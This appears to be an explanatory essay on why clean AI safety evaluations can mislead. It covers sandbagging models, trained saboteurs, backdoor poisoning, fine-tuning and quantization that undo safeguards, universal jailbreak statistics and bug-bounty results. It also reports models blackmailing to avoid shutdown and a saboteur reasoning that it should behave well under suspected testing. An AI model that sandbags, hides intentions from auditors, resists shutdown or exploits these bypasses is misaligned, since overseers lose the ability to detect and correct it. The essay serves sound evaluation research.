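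The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined every target 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest.

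At these rates, a single clean search can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and one search by chat finds nothing. At a sensitivity of 35.5%, the probability falls only to 39%, even if the search never raises a false alarm. At 22.2%, it falls to 44%. A real auditor also doesn't know in advance that there is something to find, and can't submit ten guesses. But a stronger model with more time would probably do better, since each run ended after the agent had written about 25,000 tokens (word fragments).

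Repeating the search helps with some behaviours much more than others. At the average success rate, seven independent runs would all fail only about 5% of the time. But one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws, and the chat-only agent found this in one of 16 runs. At that rate, seven runs would all miss it 64% of the time. The tool that scored best overall found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so changing the method helped far more than repeating it would have.

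A new tool can also make some behaviours harder to find. When the agent received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found models' habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found their strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The agent explored less on its own and often followed up Petri's suggestions instead. A red team that switches to a better method may therefore miss some failures it used to catch.

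### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also pass a test for dangerous abilities by performing below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect sandbagging. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones.

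Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, imitated a model about a ninth of its size unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and a minor formatting detail in the prompt controlled whether it did. Two of the three honest models had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that their makers had added to arouse false suspicion.

The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident that Cedar, which was dishonest, was the only one that should be deployed. One of the honest models was a copy of the small model they already had as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity had correctly flagged Cedar, but the testers didn't rely on them, partly because double negatives also triggered them.

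The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained every model except the padded copy on one correct solution to a test problem, then checked whether each model's score on the whole test jumped. They had no time for the padded copy. Cedar's score jumped, and they identified it. They also cleared one honest model, which brought the total to two out of five.

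But they also became less sure of a correct suspicion. Their estimate of the chance that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49% because it had behaved well on other tasks. They hadn't had time to try the new method on hacking exercises, the only place where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on those exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one demonstration restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also raised one honest model's score on a science test by ten points, which made that model look as if it had been sandbagging too. A developer who only needs to know the most a model can do could train it on a few correct solutions and then measure its ability, without first finding out whether it is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution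 that abilities behind a password may be unusually easy to recover. The exercise also can't provide a general detection rate, because it used one team of testers and only ten models, including five from an easier practice game.

Testers did much better when the models made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a light version of the company's usual pre-release audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly in under two hours.

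The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the incriminating conversations almost every time, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The harmless models in this experiment also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' averages look normal. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A report that gives only averages can therefore look clean even when the test found the problem.

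### Training that weakens refusals

Experiments with planted behaviours show how often a search misses something. Other experiments test whether behaviour that safety training has suppressed comes back when somebody changes the model.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's customer service for this purpose cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Ten other examples with no openly harmful content had much the same effect, and a filter for toxic training data would not have caught them.

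Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though by less. This result matters more for dormant bypasses, because it involves no attacker. A school could train a model to tutor its pupils and unknowingly make it less safe on subjects unrelated to tutoring. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse.

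They tested each model with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and collected only the most likely answer to each. The results probably understate how often the weakened models would fail in use, because Angell and colleagues found many more harmful answers when they sampled answers at random.

### Compression that restores unlearned knowledge

Companies often compress a model by storing each of its numerical weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed models after unlearning, which is further training to remove specific knowledge, such as the text of a book. The models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

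The reason is rounding. Compression to *N* bits replaces each weight *w* in a group with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, 4-bit compression rounds the group's weights to multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values stay distinct. Developers keep the changes small during unlearning to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, which makes them easy to erase. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value at 4 bits as they would have without unlearning.

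Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge after compression to 8 or 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed but mostly good results. After compression to 4 bits, the score for remembered facts rose from about 19 to 29 on a set of news articles and fell from about 31 to 25 on a set of books. Once researchers knew that compression could undo unlearning, they could test for it and design against it, but that doesn't protect a model against changes nobody has thought to test.

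Compression sometimes fails to restore an unlearned ability even without a special defence. In an experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut one model's score by 78.9 points to zero, and the score stayed at zero after 4-bit compression. Jailbreaks and other prompting methods also failed to restore it. The paper still classifies this kind of forgetting as reversible, because further training changes the weights much more than compression does. A model can therefore pass both prompting and compression tests and still be close to regaining the ability.

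### Tampering as a test

If small changes to a model can bring back what safety training suppressed, testers can make such changes on purpose. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, did this with 65 versions of an open model that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They tried five attacks that change only the input and six that change the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would give about 25%, for five of the eight unlearning methods:

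| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning the model with representation rerouting brought back most of the knowledge within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. A tester who tried only the input attacks would have concluded that almost all of it was gone. Some of the examples came from biology papers, so the model could have learned a little from them. But they were very little material for learning a subject, and most of the scores rose close to the original model's level, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the model.

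The implications for jailbreaks are less clear. Attackers can't alter a model's weights if its developer keeps them private, and there may be no input that unlocks the same knowledge. Tampering is similar to the viral outgrowth assay, but the assay usually underestimates the reservoir, while tampering is likely to overestimate what people can extract from a model with prompts.

Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is useful as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge input attacks can recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models when compared with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which was unknown to the researchers who had chosen the other methods. On a few models, then, even fine-tuning gave too low an estimate. All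 the models were derived from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and larger ones may behave differently.

A clean result is much more convincing if tampering with the model also reveals nothing. Tamper attack resistance came closest to meeting this standard, but the resulting model scored 0.12 on a conversation test, against 0.78 for the original, and often struggled to write fluently. No method in the study both removed the knowledge thoroughly and left a useful model.

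### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In the experiments so far, a change to the model uncovered behaviour that earlier training had put there. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that training data with no visible effect on its own can produce a backdoor when mixed with harmless data.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers instructed an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the original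 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the first 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, and the model links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so no German appears. The additional lists show the model that the task alone doesn't go with German, and it links German to the name instead. They express this in a formula for the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversations with the trigger:

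*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the main pattern but not every result. For instance, another model learned the German backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

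The effect also occurred, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on minor tasks under instructions that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instructions, not much more than the 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples were a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With ordinary instructions, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a standard test would have found nothing unusual.

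A developer who checks each batch of data separately could approve both batches and still produce the backdoor, which is a real weakness in data checks. But the poisoned and clean examples were always part of the same training run, so these experiments don't show that clean data can activate a dormant backdoor in a finished model. It is still an open question whether the effect also occurs when the clean data arrives in a later update, and Clarke and colleagues tested only small models.

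### What a retest would catch

Developers normally retest a model after changing it, but most of these experiments omit that step. A few hundred ordinary harmful requests would be enough to reveal the damage that Qi and colleagues caused with ten harmful examples, because the model became more harmful in all 11 categories. That many requests would be too few to detect a failure rate doubling from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

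The compression problem is also easy to catch if the developer tests the compressed version that users will receive. A backdoor like the one in *Homeopathic Learning* is harder to catch, because the retest will be clean unless it includes the trigger. Developers can't retest some changes at all, such as those people make when they download an open model and fine-tune or compress it themselves. Before releasing an open model, developers could run *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for comparing models before and after harmless and hostile fine-tuning.

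Safety can also get worse between a company's own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mention that when Anthropic assessed Claude 4 during its training, it found problems including increased susceptibility to jailbreaks. They don't say how large the increase was or which jailbreaks were involved, but the example shows that an assessment during training can reveal such a problem.

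These experiments show several ways a jailbreak could stop working after a fix and work again after a routine update, but none of them follows a particular jailbreak through that sequence. Experiments designed to cause the problem also can't measure how often it happens in practice, which depends on what developers change and how well they retest.

### Safety training that doesn't carry over

A model can also start to fail without any change to its weights when people use it in situations that its safety training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues studied Claude models acting as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with tools such as email. In fictional scenarios, some of the models blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time used chats without tools. This training had been sufficient for chatbots, but the good behaviour didn't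 fully carry over to agents.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned before safety training, including from science fiction about badly behaved AI.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios like those in the test reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often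 than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training.

The test had become much less sensitive. It no longer detected a tendency that other tests still detected, so anyone who looked only at the improved score would have thought the tendency was gone. The same could happen if a developer trains a model on the jailbreaks from the last red-team exercise and then tests it on them again. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. But it would be a mistake to treat a model's success on the old jailbreaks as evidence that it would resist different ones.

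Other training carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude has nothing to gain by misbehaving. This data set was about 28 times smaller than the set of test-like scenarios, but it improved the test score as much and did better on the broad audit. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. So a model may be safe in situations where it hasn't been tested, but the only way to find out is to test it in situations that played no part in its training.

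### When a model recognises a test

Testing is further complicated if the model can detect that it is being tested. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an order to release another AI model without permission. Its private reasoning included its goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the situation was a test. In that case, according to the reasoning, refusing would build trust and give the model more freedom to do damage later. The model then checked the company's rules, found that the order was invalid and refused.

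Anyone who read only the final answer would have recorded a pass. The model's reasoning revealed its intentions because the researchers hadn't trained it to hide them. But they had trained it to be a saboteur, so the example shows that a model can reason this way, not that released models do.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a simulated AI company, where the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They looked separately at whether the models could distinguish a test from real use and whether they tended to do so unprompted. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and its behaviour in the test would then still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

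Researchers can check whether a model's recognition of a test affects the result by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes such a check on audits for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task properly. After the researchers gave the auditing program instructions, tools and code from actual use, the realism win rate, which measures how well the audits pass for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models did not cheat significantly more or less often.

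This is some evidence that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating. It isn't conclusive, because even the improved audits were still some way from passing as real use, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might have suspected that both versions were tests.

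## Repeated tests of released models

The best evidence about what testers miss comes from outsiders who attack one released model after another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

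### Hours of expert work

Since none of these systems got a clean result, AISI measures progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, adds two comparisons to the main one in the report:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
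| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the testers used an attack that was already public on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. A red team that stopped after six hours would have reported a clean result for the newer model, although slightly more work would have broken it.

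The fortyfold increase comes partly from comparing an attack the testers looked up with one they had to invent. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent devising the public attack. AISI doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve. If the testers were more skilled by the second test, the increase in hours understates how much the safeguards improved.

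Protection is uneven mainly because companies choose where to put their strongest safeguards, and many have focused on biological weapons. In data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a more capable successor is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. A clean result for biology is also weak evidence about other subjects. Even within a single subject, AISI found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

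### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

More recently, AISI attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026). Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the answers, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

The testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

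Timm and colleagues' clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, dates from the week of 13 July and also covered cyberattacks. It doesn't contradict AISI's result, because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had inside information, while Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks, and OpenAI had made changes between the tests. But if AISI was right to expect more jailbreaks of the same kind, the fixed attacks missed them.

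OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With them on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked this particular attack, but OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model.

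### What the price of a jailbreak means

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested their 1,500 attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again with a 50% threshold, and then tried those that passed on the full set of 72, with a 75% threshold. The first stage eliminates few good attacks, since one with a 75% success rate has about a 97% chance of passing it.

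From the random combinations of techniques, they estimated that an attacker with their software would spend an average of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24 for a Grok jailbreak that only has to work for cyberattack requests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, so the figure of more than $14,000 for these models is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists.

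If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would count as universal jailbreaks. That limit and the $14,000 price apply only to this kind of search. Before GPT-5.6 launched, AISI's experts often needed no more than a few hours to break it, although they had the help of inside information. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000.

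The automated judge also makes the zeros less informative because it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record the required 75%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of true jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal.

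The errors can't be spread that evenly in practice, because Timm and colleagues did find universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, some attacks that worked on more than 75% of requests probably scored below the threshold. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the ranking of the models. This is plausible because the gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none is very large, but it doesn't make the zeros more certain.

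Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested two weeks earlier, had also resisted all the attacks. This is some reassurance that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't reopen well-known weaknesses when they moved to newer models. But any weakness these attacks couldn't expose in the older models could have gone unnoticed in the newer ones too.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

The most direct count of bypasses carried from one model to the next comes from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its catalogue of known ones against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many worked on three successive models from Anthropic:

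- 130 on Claude Opus 4.7
- 91 on Claude Opus 4.8
- 11 on Claude Fable 5

0DIN markets a tool that scans models for known jailbreaks, so it benefits when readers believe old jailbreaks remain a threat. But the steep fall is good publicity for Anthropic, and Hall gives the company credit for it. Hall expects the last number to rise, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing.

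The eleven jailbreaks show that a new model can be vulnerable to known methods on its first day. They also show how much a clean result depends on the definition of a failure. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. Hall doesn't say how many requests a jailbreak had to work on to be counted, or on which subjects. Many of the 91 may have been narrow or produced output outside the leaderboard's five fields.

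The fall from 130 to 11 is harder to interpret. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. The catalogue may also exaggerate the improvement. If researchers found many of its jailbreaks by attacking Opus 4.7 or older models, it favors jailbreaks that work on those models. A new model could resist most of them and still be vulnerable to just as many others. The drop from 91 to 11 is probably too large for this bias to explain fully, because the same bias would have affected the smaller drop from 130 to 91. The shortened test may also account for some of the drop to 11.

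Like the totals for the two Grok models, these counts don't show whether any jailbreak started working again. All 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 may have been among the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, in which case 39 stopped working and none returned. Or 71 may have worked on both models, while 20 others failed on Opus 4.7 but worked on Opus 4.8. If those 20 had also worked on an even earlier model, they would closely resemble HIV rebound, because they would have worked, stopped working and then worked again after an update. To tell these cases apart, 0DIN would have to publish the results for each jailbreak on each model.

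OpenAI runs a similar check on its own models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI retested it with jailbreaks from previous testing periods and ran new automated attacks. Retesting can show whether a known bypass has returned, and the new attacks are meant to find unrecorded ones.

### A weaker layer behind a clean result

Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that an update had weakened one layer of safeguards, even though the complete system still passed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate biology classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused a set of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had usually refused these requests under the same conditions.

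SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with all the safeguards had refused every time, before and after the fix. Somebody who tested only the finished product would have seen no change, even though the system had relied almost entirely on its classifiers to block these requests before the fix. Any bypass that got past the classifiers would probably have worked, and so would the plain requests if OpenAI had later loosened the filters. This is the clearest example here of how an update can create a dormant bypass, but OpenAI fixed the problem before release and SecureBio doesn't report that anyone exploited it.

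OpenAI measured a smaller decline in GPT-5.6 Sol, again without the outer safeguards. On its most serious biology requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% with GPT-5.5 to 94.3%. This difference could be due to chance. Testers would need about 3,300 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The new model was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions.

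### Scores that don't form a trend

OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 report against comparing models over time using the scores developers published at launch, because policies, test sets and automated judges change. For example, OpenAI has merged the categories "hate" and "harassment". For older models, the report's tables give the scores of recent versions, which may differ from those OpenAI published at launch.

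Changes in method can also prevent a developer from checking its own predictions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce forbidden content in real conversations. It later changed the forecasting system so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates.

The choice of requests can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. OpenAI built its current benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 requests, a tester who sends each one once will see about 100 failures. If the tester keeps only those 100 requests and sends them to the same model again, it will fail only about ten. A new model that was exactly as unsafe would also fail about ten, so the developer would appear to have fixed 90% of the problem. In practice some requests are consistently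 harder than others, so the effect would be smaller.

Differences in scoring can be just as misleading, as Nguyen and colleagues showed when they scored one attack in several ways. A stricter judge could account for the entire drop between two published scores.

A fair comparison of two models uses the same attacks, judge and number of attempts for both. The leaderboard's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 comes close. The newer model had a higher limit on answer length, but Timm and colleagues found that the lower limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. OpenAI now makes a similar comparison using ordinary conversations. It takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, has the two models it is comparing write the final answer, and compares how often each breaks OpenAI's rules.

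By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content about as often as GPT-5.5 overall, although forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. This method can show how an update changes the model's responses under current use, but not how the model would respond if people started using it differently. Most users also aren't trying to jailbreak it.

### Months without a public report

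A period with no reported jailbreaks is incomplete data, because a bypass becomes public only if somebody finds it and then discloses it. Suppose a model has *B* bypasses. During some period, outsiders have a chance *f* of finding each one, and a chance *r* of making public what they find. If the bypasses are independent of one another,

P(no public report) = (1 − *fr*)^*B*

Suppose a released model has 20 bypasses, each with a 30% chance of being found. If only one in ten discoveries becomes public, there is a 54% chance that none of the bypasses is publicly reported. If eight in ten become public, that chance falls to 0.4%. The lack of public reports is therefore strong evidence against 20 bypasses if most discoveries become public, but almost no evidence if few do.

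Nobody seems to have measured *r* for jailbreaks, but there are good reasons to think it is low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but researchers first have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A paid programme can therefore increase the number of jailbreaks found while reducing the number made public.

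Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement and publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. If more reports appear about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, these rules may be part of the reason. A rise in reports after a programme opens also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less safe.

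Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Researchers may also hesitate because trying to get harmful output breaks the developers' terms of use, and because it is unclear whether the usual legal protections for security research apply.

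Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and both authors want an independent organisation to collect jailbreak reports and publish statistics. This gives them a stake in the argument, but the exclusions and confidentiality rules they describe come from the companies' own terms. Developers know about more jailbreaks than the public does, but they grade the severity themselves and have a reason to understate it.

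Official testers may publish nothing about a model because they don't have it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request concerned models released on 22 September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI has found a jailbreak in every system it tested, but that record doesn't cover systems it never received.

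## Two clean results and what followed

Anthropic has twice announced that outside attackers spent more than a thousand hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. People soon reported attacks that worked both times. Both cases are documented well enough to examine what, if anything, the original attackers missed.

### Five clean days in a public test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first case. Anthropic invited independent attackers to try to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was guarded by a prototype of the company's classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such a jailbreak, but nobody found one.

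The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run. Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which left about 440 successful attacks. The company therefore knew that individual attacks could get through, but it hoped to prevent any single method from working for every forbidden request.

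From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could take part in a public demonstration and try to get the new version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their four methods a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the method for some of the other questions. The remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak.

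Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, so the universal jailbreak would almost certainly have worked on the first day too. A five-day test would have given a clean result even though the system was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak is a clear example of an untried input. The attackers' motivation may have changed, though, because Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

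It is harder to say whether the prototype's clean result hid anything, because the demonstration tested a different system. The lighter version may simply have been weaker. But the two results don't show that it was. Suppose successes arrive at random, at the rate seen in the demonstration. The chance that a 3,000-hour test finds none then depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number in 3,700 hours | Chance of none in 3,000 hours |
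|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 44% |
| A universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | 20% |
| Detailed answers to all eight questions by any means | 4 | 4% |

The first row most closely matches the prototype's test, which required a single jailbreak for all the questions. By that standard, a prototype as vulnerable as its successor would have had a good chance of a clean result.

This calculation treats all hours of attack as equal, which they weren't. The demonstration had fewer questions, and an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic doesn't report trying the four winning methods on the prototype, which would have compared the systems directly.

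The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26%. The company regraded the submissions of the two people who had got stuck on the last question, so grading errors probably did not hide a fifth winner.

The definition of failure made a much larger difference than the choice of grader. All 339 participants passed the first question, so each got at least one detailed answer that the classifiers should have blocked. Counting everyone who got such an answer would have given 339 successful attackers, compared with one if only universal jailbreaks counted.

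### The thousand hours before Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with extra classifiers for subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding failures, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

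In a footnote to the announcement, the company defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". A method that needs extra work for each new situation doesn't qualify. This definition is stricter than the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use.

CyberScoop noticed that the announcement didn't say whether testers had found partial jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that they had. It also reports that participants in the public bounty spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but the probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, was a version trained for Opus 4.8. The participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task.

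A smaller private bounty did use Fable 5, and all 2,000 submissions failed. The public bounty had two successes in 100,000 attempts, and at that rate there is about a 96% chance that 2,000 attempts would all fail. The private result therefore can't show that Fable 5 was better protected than Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards.

Attackers in both bounties also couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier had blocked them. These limits made success less likely even against weak safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that they reduce its confidence in the results.

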